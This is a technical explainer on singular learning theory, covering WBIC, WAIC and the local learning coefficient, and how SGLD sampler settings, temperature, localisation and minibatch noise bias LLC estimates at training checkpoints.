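The basin with the lower free energy gets more of the posterior weight. The free energies are equal when 0.01n = 20 log n, at about n = 19,800. With 10,000 data points, nearly all the weight is on the simple basin, even though the complex one has the lower loss. The switch is fairly sharp because the odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy. About 1,000 extra data points are enough to move the weight from 99% on the simple basin to 99% on the complex one.

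The omitted terms can greatly change the number of data points at which the switch happens. Suppose the complex basin's λ of 30 comes from 60 ordinary quadratic directions, and we make each one 100 times as steep. The basin becomes ten times narrower in every direction, so its volume falls by a factor of 10⁶⁰ and its free energy rises by 138. The switch then happens at about 34,700 data points, although neither λ has changed.

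The calculation describes how a Bayesian posterior changes with the amount of data, n, which is constant within an ordinary training run, so the switch does not directly model a network suddenly learning something during training. The posterior also assigns probability to both basins at once, whereas gradient descent moves one set of parameters along a path that may never reach the basin with the lower free energy. Lau and colleagues suggest that the competition between fit and complexity could help explain how learning unfolds during training. They note that the link between λ and which solutions a model tends to learn is rigorous only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect it also holds for stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method.

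Ohzeki (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Model Selection via Finite-Time Thermodynamics*, tries to close this gap. The standard derivations assume sampling or training long enough to reach equilibrium, so Ohzeki proposes a version of λ that depends on the training algorithm and its running time. He sees no reason to expect it to rise or fall steadily during training. The proposal is theoretical and assumes that the distribution of training endpoints has a suitable mathematical form. Ohzeki acknowledges that this assumption is not a theorem for arbitrary training methods.

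### WBIC

Using the free energy formula directly requires knowing λ, which depends on the unknown true distribution of the data. Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) can be computed without knowing λ. It is the average of the total loss nL over a modified posterior, in which the weight on L (the inverse temperature) is n/log n instead of n.

This works because of the volume law. If the volume grows as ε^λ and the weight falls as e^(−nβε), where nβ is the inverse temperature, the average excess loss is λ/(nβ). With β = 1/log n, the total excess over n data points is λ log n, which is the penalty in the free energy, so a single average gives both leading terms.

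Comparing the averages at two inverse temperatures gives an estimate of λ itself. Watanabe tested this on reduced-rank regression, a linear network with one hidden layer, where the exact values are known. He used six inputs, six outputs, a true mapping of rank 3 and 100 training sets of 500 examples each:

| Hidden units | Half the parameter count | Exact λ | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 13.5 | 13.44 |
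| 4 | 24 | 15 | 14.69 |
| 5 | 30 | 16 | 15.74 |
| 6 | 36 | 17 | 16.53 |

Three hidden units are enough to represent the true mapping. Each additional unit adds 6 to half the parameter count but only 1 or 1.5 to λ. The estimates are close to the exact values but slightly lower, and Watanabe attributes the difference to the lower-order terms, including the multiplicity. WBIC also selected the three-unit model for all 100 training sets.

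The criterion's result depends on the temperature. In *Learning under Singularity*, Liu and Suzuki (2024) used the criterion to estimate the number of components in a mixture of two bell-shaped clusters. It gave the correct answer of two at Watanabe's inverse temperature, but three at ten times that value. The formula predicts this because multiplying the inverse temperature by ten divides the complexity penalty by ten.

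### WAIC and a different effective parameter count

WBIC estimates the free energy, as BIC does. The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) estimates the expected loss on new data, as AIC does. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, defines it as the training loss of the Bayesian prediction, which averages the model's predictions over the posterior, plus a penalty of 1/n times the functional variance:

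functional variance = Σᵢ Var[log p(xᵢ | w)].

To compute the functional variance, we take the variance of each training example xᵢ's log probability across the posterior and add these variances up. Moving the parameters in a direction that leaves the predictions unchanged adds nothing to the sum, so it doesn't matter if the posterior stretches along a curve or has several branches. In the earlier example where DIC gave y = abx a negative count, the functional variance is about 1, which is the right answer.

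In a regular model that can represent the truth, the functional variance approaches k and WAIC agrees with AIC. The functional variance is thus an effective parameter count, and it remains valid in singular models. However, half its limiting value is the singular fluctuation, ν, which can differ from λ. Watanabe shows that the expected loss on new data exceeds the lowest possible loss by about λ/n and the expected training loss by about 2ν/n.

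The one-parameter model from the previous section, which assumes a variance of 1 for data whose variance is 4, has λ = 1/2 because its loss is an ordinary quadratic. But its functional variance is about 4, the same as Takeuchi's penalty, so ν = 2. If the data had a variance of 9 instead, the functional variance would be about 9 and λ would still be 1/2. λ and ν could therefore change separately during training, so neither can be used as a substitute for the other.

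Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku (2025), in *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models*, derived a relation between the two criteria. For large n, on average over datasets,

n × WAIC ≈ WBIC − λ(log n − 1) + ν′,

where ν′ is the singular fluctuation at WBIC's inverse temperature. In a regular model that can represent the truth, λ and ν′ are both k/2, and the difference between the criteria comes to (k/2) log n − k, exactly the difference between the penalties in BIC and AIC. In a singular model the gap between the criteria depends on both λ and ν′.

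The equation could also halve the computation needed for WAIC and WBIC, which normally require samples from two different posteriors. Hayashi and colleagues show that the WBIC samples are enough to approximate both. They estimate λ from the spread of the total loss across those samples, using a method from *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019). The error in WAIC would be larger, and they have not yet tested the approach numerically.

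### Singular BIC

If mathematicians have already worked out λ for a family of models, another option is to put the exact values into BIC. But Drton and Plummer point out that the right λ depends on the true distribution, which the statistician is trying to find. Estimating the distribution first and looking up its λ doesn't help, because λ jumps at the singularities. In their mixture model, λ is 3/4 for a single bell curve and 3/2 for any true mixture, however close together the two components are. Even when there is only one component, an estimate from finite data will almost always show two slightly different ones, so the lookup would give 3/2 instead of 3/4.

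Their singular BIC averages the approximations that would hold under different candidate truths, with weights that depend on the data. It reduces to BIC for regular models. It needs no posterior sampling, but Liu and Suzuki point out that it needs exact learning coefficients, few of which are known.

Ordinary BIC can still work in singular models when the aim is to choose a model. *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026) proves that, under explicit assumptions, BIC eventually selects the smallest adequate model in factor analysis, which explains many measurements with a few hidden variables. This result is consistent with the singular theory because a criterion can choose the right model without approximating the free energy correctly.

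### The local learning coefficient

Watanabe's λ describes a whole model, so like AIC's parameter count, it stays the same throughout a training run. Lau and colleagues made it depend on the network's current parameters by measuring volume only inside a small ball around one solution w*. No point in the ball may have a lower loss than w*. The resulting exponent is the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ(w*). The global λ is the smallest LLC among the solutions with the lowest loss.

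Solutions that compute the same function can have different LLCs. The model y = w₁w₂²x has excess loss w₁²w₂⁴ when the true slope is zero. At both (w₁, w₂) = (0, 1) and (1, 0), it outputs zero for every input. Near (0, 1), w₂ is close to 1, so the loss is roughly w₁² and the LLC is 1/2. Near (1, 0), the loss is roughly w₂⁴ and the LLC is 1/4. If training moved the parameters from the first point to the second along the axes, where the loss is zero, the exact LLC would fall by half while the function stayed the same.

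The LLC avoids some false alarms of the curvature-based counts. Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC doesn't change under any smooth, reversible change of variables that preserves the loss. When weight decay moves the parameters of y = abx along a curve where ab is constant, the eigenvalue sum changes but the LLC stays at 1/2.

A harder problem for tracking learning is that the learning coefficient is defined only at a local minimum of the loss on unlimited data, and a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't one. If the loss decreases in some direction from the checkpoint, the nearby parameter settings with a loss at most ε higher include everything on the downhill side. Their volume doesn't shrink to zero as ε does, so the exponent doesn't measure complexity. The sampler used in practice still returns a number at such a checkpoint, but the definition no longer justifies interpreting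 it as a learning coefficient.

Exact values are available mainly for linear networks. For reduced-rank regression with M inputs, N outputs, H hidden units and a true mapping of rank r, Liu and Suzuki reproduce a formula by Miki Aoyagi that covers every case. Unless one of the layers is much larger or smaller than the others, it is

λ = MN/2 − (M + N − H − r)²/8,

with m = 1 if M + N + H + r is even. If that sum is odd, λ is 1/8 higher and m = 2. The model y = abx is the smallest case, with M = N = H = 1. For a true slope of zero, r is 0 and the formula gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2, in agreement with the area of the cross. For any other slope, r is 1 and it gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

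Aoyagi has since extended the result to deep linear networks, which have any number of layers but no nonlinear functions between them. Lau and colleagues applied her formula to randomly generated networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers and found that λ tended to fall with depth, even though the deeper networks had more parameters. However, *From Global to Local* (2025) points out that the formula gives only the lowest LLC among the best solutions. It doesn't identify which solutions have that value.

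Results for nonlinear networks are mostly bounds rather than exact values. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds on the LLC, and *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (2026) gives a bound on λ that grows more slowly than the network's width. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm for the exact LLC of any polynomial loss, but only with two parameters. Exact values are also known for small networks with quadratic activations. With ReLU or GELU, the nonlinear functions common in modern networks, exact values can be unavailable even for a trivial task. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) examines such networks with three inputs and a target that is always zero,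 and even there the LLC had to be estimated numerically.

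## How is the learning coefficient estimated at a training checkpoint?

The usual estimator comes from rearranging the free energy formula. The free energy of the region around a checkpoint w* is roughly nL(w*) + λ log n, so subtracting the loss term and dividing by log n leaves λ. Lau and colleagues use WBIC in place of the free energy, which is too hard to compute directly. They also replace the ball around w* with a soft pull towards it, because a sampler can't easily respect a hard boundary. The result is

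estimated LLC = nβ × (average of L over the localised posterior − L(w*)).

The localised posterior gives each parameter setting w a weight proportional to

exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖²).

A higher inverse temperature nβ concentrates the posterior on parameters with low loss, and a higher localisation strength γ concentrates it near the checkpoint. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) describe the estimate as the average increase in loss for nearby parameters, multiplied by nβ. Lau and colleagues conjecture that, under suitable conditions on γ, the soft pull towards the checkpoint gives the same coefficient as restricting the parameters to a ball around it.

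### Checking the formula by hand

Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and its loss is w². The checkpoint is at w = 0, and γ is zero. With nβ = 100, the posterior is proportional to exp(−100w²), a bell curve centered at zero with variance 1/200. The average of w² is 0.005, and multiplying it by 100 gives 1/2, the correct learning coefficient for one quadratic direction. The average is 1/(2nβ) at any inverse temperature, so multiplying it by nβ always gives 1/2.

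| Loss | Typical distance from the checkpoint | Average excess loss | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.071 | 0.005 | 1/2 |
| 100w² | 0.0071 | 0.005 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0.18 | 0.0025 | 1/4 |
| 0 (unused parameter) | unlimited | 0 | 0 |

When the valley is steeper, the sampler stays closer to the bottom, but the average loss is the same. In the quartic valley, which is more degenerate, the sampler moves more than twice as far from the bottom as in the first row, but its average loss is half as high. In general, more degeneracy means more nearby settings with low loss, so the average loss rises less and the estimate is lower.

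The last row shows why the estimator needs γ, since nothing else stops the sampler from drifting away along a flat direction. But γ also affects the directions that do matter. For a quadratic direction with curvature h, the estimate becomes

½ × h / (h + γ/nβ).

This is half of that direction's term in the classical eigenvalue sum, with γ/(nβ) as the regulariser z. If the loss were exactly quadratic, the estimated LLC would be half the classical count. The two differ where the quadratic approximation fails. For example, at the crossing point of y = abx, the classical count is zero but the estimate is positive.

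### Sampling with SGLD

Researchers can't compute the average exactly because a network has too many parameters, so they estimate it by sampling with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. One run of the sampler, called a chain, goes as follows.

1. Start at the checkpoint w* and compute its loss.
2. Draw a random minibatch of m training examples. Compute its loss and gradient at the current parameters w, and record the loss.
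3. Move the parameters downhill by (ε/2) × nβ × the gradient, where ε is the step size.
4. Add a pull back towards the start, (ε/2) × γ × (w* − w).
5. Add independent Gaussian noise with variance ε to every parameter.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the chosen number of steps.
7. Discard the losses from the early part of the chain (the burn-in), average the rest, subtract the checkpoint's loss and multiply by nβ.

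The researcher runs several chains from the same checkpoint and averages their results. If the step size ε is small enough and a chain is long enough, the chain should visit parameter settings roughly in proportion to their posterior weight.

Jesse Hoogland and colleagues give full settings for two small transformers in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. One is a two-layer language model, and the other reads pairs of inputs and outputs and predicts the next output by linear regression.

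| | Language model | Regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Network parameters | about 3 million | about 50,000 |
| Chains | 20 | 10 |
| Steps per chain | 200 | 5,000, of which 1,000 burn-in |
| Step size ε | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Localisation strength γ | 100 | 13.3 |
| Inverse temperature nβ | 21.7 | 66.7 |
| Minibatch size m | 100 | 1,024 |
| Cost for all checkpoints | about 200 GPU hours | up to 72 CPU hours |

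With the language model's settings, each step multiplies the gradient by about 0.011, pulls each parameter 5% of the way back to the checkpoint, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.032 to each parameter. In a flat direction, the pull and the noise balance after a few dozen steps, at a typical distance of 0.1 from the checkpoint. In the regression model, the pull removes only 0.2% of the distance per step, so reaching this balance takes many hundreds of steps. This is one reason its chains must be much longer.

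Each sampling step takes about as much compute as a training step, and the language model needs 4,000 of them per checkpoint. Hoogland and colleagues used fewer chains for additional training runs, which reduced the compute to about 2 TPU hours per run. They expect 100 to 10,000 samples to be enough whatever the size of the model. But Lau and colleagues had to reduce the step size from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁸ and increase the chain length from 10,000 steps to 50,000 when they went from linear networks of about a thousand parameters to linear networks of 100 million. They also used ten times as much data for the larger networks, which raised nβ, so size may not explain the whole difference.

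### What the sampler's settings do

Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. If it is too small, the chain doesn't move far enough from the checkpoint and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the chain overshoots the bottom of steep valleys and the estimate is too high or infinite. In a quadratic direction with curvature h, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − (ε/2)(nβh + γ), apart from the noise. The chain diverges once (ε/2)(nβh + γ) is greater than 2. With the language model's settings, this happens at a curvature of about 180, so a single very steep direction can ruin the estimate for the whole network.

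One solution, preconditioned SGLD, gives each parameter its own step size, which is smaller where recent gradients have been large. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses this method on transformers. *From Global to Local* compared five samplers on linear networks, and preconditioned SGLD did best.

A longer chain has more time to settle but is also more likely to escape to a different solution. Adding chains reduces the random error without increasing the risk of escape, because each chain starts from the checkpoint. But if the chains are too short to settle, averaging more of them won't correct the resulting bias.

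The minibatch size affects how noisy the gradients and recorded losses are. Hoogland and colleagues varied it from 1,024 to 8,192 in the regression model and saw a negligible effect. Recording the loss on a new minibatch instead of the one that supplied the gradient also made little difference. Reusing the minibatch takes less computation, since the sampler has already computed its loss.

No theorem guarantees that SGLD samples correctly from a neural network's posterior. *From Global to Local* explains that existing proofs assume a limit on how quickly the gradient grows, and that even linear networks with two or more layers exceed it. In the two-layer network y = abx, the loss grows as the fourth power of the parameters and the gradient as the third, so a chain that strays far enough can overshoot by more at every step. Researchers therefore have to test whether their SGLD settings work.

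### Why researchers abandon the theoretical temperature

Lau and colleagues took β = 1/log n from Watanabe's theory, which makes the inverse temperature n/log n. The regression model's sampling dataset has about a million examples, so the formula would give about 75,600. Hoogland and colleagues used 66.7, less than a thousandth of that.

This is because multiplying nβ by 1,000 also multiplies the gradient term by 1,000, and the chain diverges unless ε falls by about the same factor. Reducing ε returns the gradient term to its old size, but the added noise is proportional to √ε, so it shrinks by a factor of about 32. The random error in the minibatch gradients, which is part of the gradient term, can then be much larger than the noise that the sampler needs. Larger minibatches would reduce this error but need more compute, and the smaller steps also require longer chains.

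Hoogland and colleagues replace n with the minibatch size m and recommend nβ = m/log m. For the language model, this gives 100/log 100 = 21.7. For the regression model it would give 148, but they used 66.7, so that value must have come from elsewhere. It multiplies the gradient by exactly 0.01 at each step, and they tried similar round numbers when tuning the sampler.

Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, point out that Watanabe's theorem also covers β = β₀/log n for constants β₀ other than 1. This justifies some freedom in choosing β, but the theorem describes the limit of large n with β₀ fixed. If nβ depends only on the minibatch size, β₀ shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, so the theorem no longer applies.

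A lower inverse temperature also changes what the sampler measures. The estimate divided by nβ is the average rise in loss, so an estimate of 50 for the language model would mean that the sampled networks' loss was on average 2.3 higher than the checkpoint's. The model's test loss fell by only about 4.5 over all of training, so the sampled networks would be much worse than the checkpoint. The estimate would then describe the loss landscape at that coarse scale, far from the limit in the definition of λ.

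Chen and Murfet treat the inverse temperature as controlling the resolution of the estimate. They break the distribution of text into patterns of different strengths. Under assumptions about how the network's gradients respond to weak patterns, they prove that estimates are insensitive to patterns whose strength is below a threshold. This result could help explain why the estimator gives stable results at checkpoints that aren't exact minima of the loss. It also suggests that an estimate could miss a newly learned function that depends on a weak pattern.

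*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that raising nβ makes the estimate more local and less biased, but the chain moves less and the result is noisier. If nβ is too low, the chain may cross into another basin. The paper addresses this trade-off by estimating the LLC at several inverse temperatures, plotting the results against 1/log(nβ), and extending the fitted line to 1/log(nβ) = 0.

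### Calibration and visible failures

Before measuring a whole training run, Hoogland and colleagues try a grid of settings on the final checkpoint. They then test the chosen settings on some earlier checkpoints, because settings that work at the end of training can fail earlier. They choose the smallest γ that keeps chains from escaping and the largest nβ they can, up to the theoretical value.

Their main diagnostic is a trace, which plots the running estimate against the number of steps taken. A good trace rises from zero and levels off. They describe three kinds of failure:

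- **Exploding values.** The gradient term is too large and the estimate shoots upwards. A smaller step size or a lower nβ helps.
- **Chains that have not converged.** The step size is too small and the trace is still changing when the chain ends. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward slope in the loss can mean a serious underestimate.
- **Negative values.** The pull is too weak and the chain escapes to parameters with a lower loss than the checkpoint. The average rise in loss is then negative, and so is the estimate.

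Lau and colleagues also monitor the acceptance probability, which an exact version of the sampler would use to reject steps with large numerical errors. SGLD accepts every step, but a low value still indicates that the step size is too large. They aim for an average of 0.9 to 0.95 and compute it on only about one step in twenty to save time.

A negative estimate often means that the checkpoint isn't a minimum. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), which studies networks trained to satisfy physical equations, interprets negative values this way. But Lau and colleagues note that an estimate can also be negative when the sampling chain starts at a true local minimum and moves into a deeper one nearby.

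The effect of a slope is easy to calculate. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out the case where the loss is a straight slope with no curvature at all, and the estimate is

−(nβ)² × (gradient length)² / γ.

With the language model's settings and a gradient of length 1, the chain drifts downhill by 0.217 on average, its loss falls by the same amount, and the estimate is −4.7. If the checkpoint also has curved directions that contribute 60 to the estimate, and the gradient points along an otherwise flat direction, the sampler returns about 55 and the trace looks normal. A positive estimate is therefore not evidence that the checkpoint is close to a minimum.

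Increasing γ tenfold would shrink the slope's contribution to −0.47, but it would also suppress those of the curved directions. With the language model's settings, a direction with a curvature of 4.6 already contributes only half its full value, and one with a curvature of 0.046 contributes about 1%. Lau and colleagues warn that a very large γ makes the sampler insensitive to the local geometry, and they recommend values from 1 to 10. Hoogland and colleagues needed 100 for the two-layer model and 300 for a one-layer model. With enough localisation, their estimates were stable throughout training, but they leave open why the method works so far from a minimum.

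They also restart the random number generator from the same seed at every checkpoint. The chains then receive the same minibatches and noise each time, so much of the random error is shared and cancels when we compare neighbouring checkpoints. This makes the curve smoother without changing its overall shape. Any error common to all the checkpoints remains, so the smoother curve may still be inaccurate. Recomputing the curve with another seed shows how much of its detail depends on the seed.

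### Imai's variance estimator

The mean-loss estimator needs the checkpoint's own loss as a reference, which is a problem when the checkpoint is not a minimum. Toru Imai's estimator, from *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, avoids this by measuring how much the loss varies during sampling:

estimated λ = (nβ)² × variance of L over the posterior.

Adding a constant to every loss doesn't change the variance of the losses, so the formula needs no reference value. Watanabe estimated λ by comparing the average excess loss, about λ/(nβ), at two inverse temperatures. Imai lets the gap between the two temperatures shrink to zero, which turns the comparison into a derivative. The derivative of the average loss with respect to nβ is minus the variance of the loss. For the loss w² at nβ = 100, the variance is 0.00005, and multiplying by (nβ)² = 100² gives 1/2 again.

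Cai shows that a straight slope adds as much to the variance estimator's result as it subtracts from the previous estimator's, which is 4.7 in the example above. A checkpoint on a slope therefore appears more complex than it should with the variance estimator and simpler than it should with the previous one.

Minibatches also add random errors to the recorded losses, which tend to cancel in an average but always increase a variance. If minibatch losses have a standard deviation of 0.2 at fixed parameters, they add about 19 to the estimate at nβ = 21.7. Cai's correction evaluates the loss on several new minibatches at each sampled parameter setting, estimates the noise variance from their spread, and subtracts it. In a small image classifier, this noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance at one checkpoint. The correction requires additional loss evaluations and does not fix errors in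 which parameter settings the sampler visits.

### The empirical-loss estimator

Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, keep a reference loss but choose a different one:

estimated λ = (WBIC − nT) / log n.

Here T is Watanabe's empirical loss, the training loss of the Bayesian prediction, which WAIC also uses. As n grows, the difference between nT and the total loss at the best parameters stays bounded, while WBIC exceeds that total loss by about λ log n. Subtracting nT from WBIC and dividing by log n therefore gives λ for large n.

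This estimator is less sensitive to sampling faults than Imai's because it uses the average of the losses rather than their variance. When Takio and Suzuki added artificial outliers to a chain, this estimator's error grew in proportion to the outliers' size, while the error of Imai's estimator grew with the square of their size.

They tested the method on a normal distribution and small mixture models. Applying it to network checkpoints would be difficult because T requires the ordinary posterior, whose inverse temperature is n. For a million examples, this is about 14 times the theoretical value, which Hoogland and colleagues already found impractical for SGLD.

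## How much do bias and sampler settings change the estimate?

Cai runs the sampler on two test losses, u² and u²v², which both have a known learning coefficient of 1/2, so errors are easy to measure. The first is an ordinary quadratic valley, and the second has the form of the loss around the crossing point of y = abx, with u and v in place of a and b. The tests use an inverse temperature nβ of 10,000 and chains of 100,000 steps.

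### Step size

A sampler that takes finite steps spreads out slightly too far. Suppose that each step in the quadratic valley removes a fraction s of the distance to the bottom and then adds noise with variance ε. The variance V of the sampler's position settles where

V = (1 − s)²V + ε, which gives V = ε / (s(2 − s)).

The average excess loss times nβ is sV/ε, so the mean-loss estimator returns 1/(2 − s) instead of 1/2. Imai's variance estimator returns 2/(2 − s)². For small s, its error is about twice that of the mean-loss estimator.

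| Fraction s removed per step | Mean-loss estimate | Variance estimate |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.8 | 5.0 | 50 |

Cai's simulated mean-loss estimates were 0.528 at s = 0.1 and 0.555 at s = 0.2, almost exactly as the formula predicts.

The fraction s is proportional to the curvature, so the steepest directions have the largest errors. With the settings that Hoogland and colleagues used for their language model, s reaches 1 at a curvature of about 92. A direction that steep counts double in the estimate, even though the chain doesn't diverge until the curvature reaches about 180.

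For u²v² there is no simple formula for the step-size error, so Cai varied the step size and averaged five runs at each setting. The mean-loss estimates in this table are measured relative to the true lowest loss, which would be unknown for a real network. The variance estimates include the correction for noisy losses described below. With exact sampling, the estimates would be 0.43 and 0.42.

| Factor multiplying the gradient at each step | Mean-loss estimate | Variance estimate |
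|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 3.31 | 4.06 |
| 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 3.07 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 9.45 |

The smallest step made the estimate nearly eight times too high. The chain started at (0.2, 0.2), where nβ times the excess loss is 16, and it probably hadn't finished moving down when it ended. If a chain starts at a minimum instead, a very small step makes the estimate too low. With the largest step, the mean-loss estimate of 0.52 is close to the textbook value of 1/2, but the variance estimate has a standard deviation of 4.9 across runs. A plausible value from one estimator is therefore weak evidence that the step size is right.

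### Temperature and localisation

Even a perfect sampler would return about 0.43 for u²v² at these settings, because the learning coefficient describes the limit of infinite nβ and this loss approaches its limit very slowly. Cai derives an exact formula for a sampler centred on the crossing point. When nβ is much larger than γ², the mean-loss estimate is approximately

1/2 − 1/(log(16nβ/γ²) − 0.58).

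The missing part shrinks only with the logarithm of nβ. To get from 0.43 to 0.49 without changing the localisation strength γ, a researcher would have to raise nβ from 10⁴ to about 10⁴¹. The localisation strength also appears in the logarithm, so changing γ changes the answer too. The exact formula gives these values:

| Inverse temperature nβ | Localisation strength γ | Estimate with perfect sampling |
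|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.18 |
| 21.7 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 21.7 | 100 | 0.002 |

The last row uses the language model's settings. A crossing like this would add almost nothing to that model's estimated LLC, because the pull towards the checkpoint keeps the sampler where u²v² is practically flat. A much steeper crossing would add a noticeable amount, so the settings partly determine which structures the estimate includes.

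Plotting estimates against 1/log(nβ) and extending a line through them to zero removes some of the temperature error. For u²v² with γ = 0.25, perfect sampling gives 0.42 at nβ = 1,000 and 0.44 at nβ = 100,000, and the line through those two points gives 0.47 at zero. This is closer to the true value of 1/2 than either estimate, but still too low, because the true curve also depends on γ and is not quite straight.

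Localisation has a different effect when the checkpoint is not at the crossing. Cai centred the pull on (0.2, 0.2) and varied its strength. The mean-loss estimate was 1.73 at γ = 400, 0.49 at γ = 100 and 0.33 at γ = 25, and it stayed between 0.38 and 0.40 for all the weaker pulls, down to γ = 0.0004. The estimate at γ = 100 is closest to the coefficient of 1/2, but only because the estimate passes through 1/2 as it falls from 1.73 to 0.33. The estimates from the weaker pulls are more trustworthy because they barely change with γ, although they are further from 1/2.

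### Minibatch noise

Minibatches add noise to the gradients that move the sampler and to the losses it records. Lau and colleagues checked the combined effect on the mean-loss estimator by comparing SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), a standard sampler that uses the whole dataset and rejects steps with large numerical errors. The test network had ten inputs, two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, and ten outputs. SGLD used minibatches of 32 examples, and the full datasets ranged from 100 to 100,000 examples. The two samplers gave similar estimates at every dataset size, and SGLD was much faster on the larger datasets.

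This is reassuring, but both samplers started at the parameters that had generated the data, so the test doesn't cover checkpoints from the middle of training. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) reports the same comparison and notes that switching to minibatches removes the theoretical guarantee that the estimate is unbiased.

Noise in the recorded losses distorts the variance estimator far more, because this estimator multiplies the noise's variance by (nβ)². In Cai's tests, each recorded loss was the average of 64 noisy evaluations with a standard deviation of 0.002. This noise adds 10,000² × 0.002² / 64 = 6.25 to an estimate that should be about 0.5.

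| Estimator | u² | u²v² |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss, true lowest loss as reference | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Mean loss, lowest recorded loss as reference | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Variance, uncorrected | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Variance, noise subtracted | 0.58 | 0.43 |

The second row shows why a noisy minimum is a bad reference. The lowest of tens of thousands of noisy losses almost certainly has strongly negative noise, and a reference only 0.001 too low adds 10 to the estimate.

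Cai's correction gives nearly the right answer for both losses with enough evaluations at each point. When the number of evaluations was two instead of 64, the corrected estimate for u²v² was 1.83, with a standard deviation of 1.20. Part of this error comes from replacing negative results with zero, which raises the average.

A different remedy is to change the sampler so that a noisy gradient can't move a parameter far in one step. The sampler in *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues, 2026) moves every parameter up or down by the same fixed distance at each step, and the gradient affects only the probability of each direction. For example, with a distance of 0.02 and a gradient of 20, a parameter moves down with probability 60% and up with probability 40%. Its average movement is −0.004, the same as in SGLD with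 the corresponding step size. If an unusual minibatch gives a gradient of 1,000, SGLD moves the parameter by about 0.2, while the new sampler still moves it by 0.02.

Mensch and colleagues prove that their bound on the sampling error is never larger than the corresponding bound for SGLD. The difference comes from minibatch noise in the size of each parameter's steps, which the new sampler removes by fixing the distance. In a 50-parameter regression, SGLD's error exploded as the step size increased, but the new sampler remained stable at every batch size. A very large gradient would require a probability above 100%, so they cap the probability, which can introduce bias, though they saw no serious problem in practice. However, they tested the sampler on Bayesian regression and classification, which aim for an accurate posterior or accurate predictions, and an LLC estimate could be more sensitive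 to the cap.

### A checkpoint on a slope

None of the errors so far requires the checkpoint to be badly placed, but most checkpoints from the middle of training are not at a minimum. Cai's result for a straight slope, where the two estimators err by equal and opposite amounts, follows from a short calculation. At a displacement x from the checkpoint w*, the loss is

L(w* + x) = L(w*) + g · x,

where g is the gradient. The second derivatives are all zero, so there is no curvature to measure, and there is no minimum at which to define a learning coefficient. The sampler's distribution is proportional to

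exp(−nβ g · x − (γ/2)‖x‖²).

Completing the square turns this into a bell curve centred at x = −nβ g/γ, with variance 1/γ in every direction. The sampler therefore moves downhill until the pull back towards the checkpoint balances the slope. At the centre of the bell curve, g · x is −nβ‖g‖²/γ, so this is the average change in loss. The mean-loss estimator multiplies it by nβ and returns

−(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ.

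The variance of g · x is ‖g‖²/γ. The variance estimator multiplies it by (nβ)² and returns

+(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ.

Adding a constant to the loss doesn't change the variance, but a slope does, because the loss changes as the sampler moves up and down the slope, and these changes look like genuine variation.

The variance estimator can do much better than the mean-loss estimator when the slope is the side of a valley. Suppose the loss is w², with nβ = 100 and γ = 1, and the checkpoint is at w = 0.1, while the bottom is at w = 0. The sampler moves to the bottom and explores the valley. Its average loss there is 0.005, but the checkpoint's loss is 0.01, so the mean-loss estimator returns about 100 × (0.005 − 0.01) = −0.5. The variance estimator returns about 0.5, the correct answer. It has this advantage only if the slope leads to a bottom that the sampler can reach. On a long slope with a strong pull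 toward the checkpoint, both estimators have the full error.

### Five estimates from the same networks

Cai then compared the estimators on five small image classifiers trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The networks shared a three-layer design but used different random seeds. Each trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data) without momentum or weight decay. At each checkpoint, five chains sampled the surrounding parameters with nβ = 10,000. To correct the variance, Cai evaluated the loss on 512 separate minibatches at every sampled point.

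Three of the five estimates use the average sampled loss and differ only in what they subtract from it. The reference is the checkpoint's own loss, the lowest loss on the sampler's path, or the lowest loss on the path from the final checkpoint. The other two are the variance with and without the correction. These are averages over the five networks:

| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
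| Test loss | 0.774 | 0.094 | 0.075 |
| Mean loss, checkpoint as reference | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Mean loss, path minimum as reference | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Mean loss, final minimum as reference | 4,323 | 503 | 91 |
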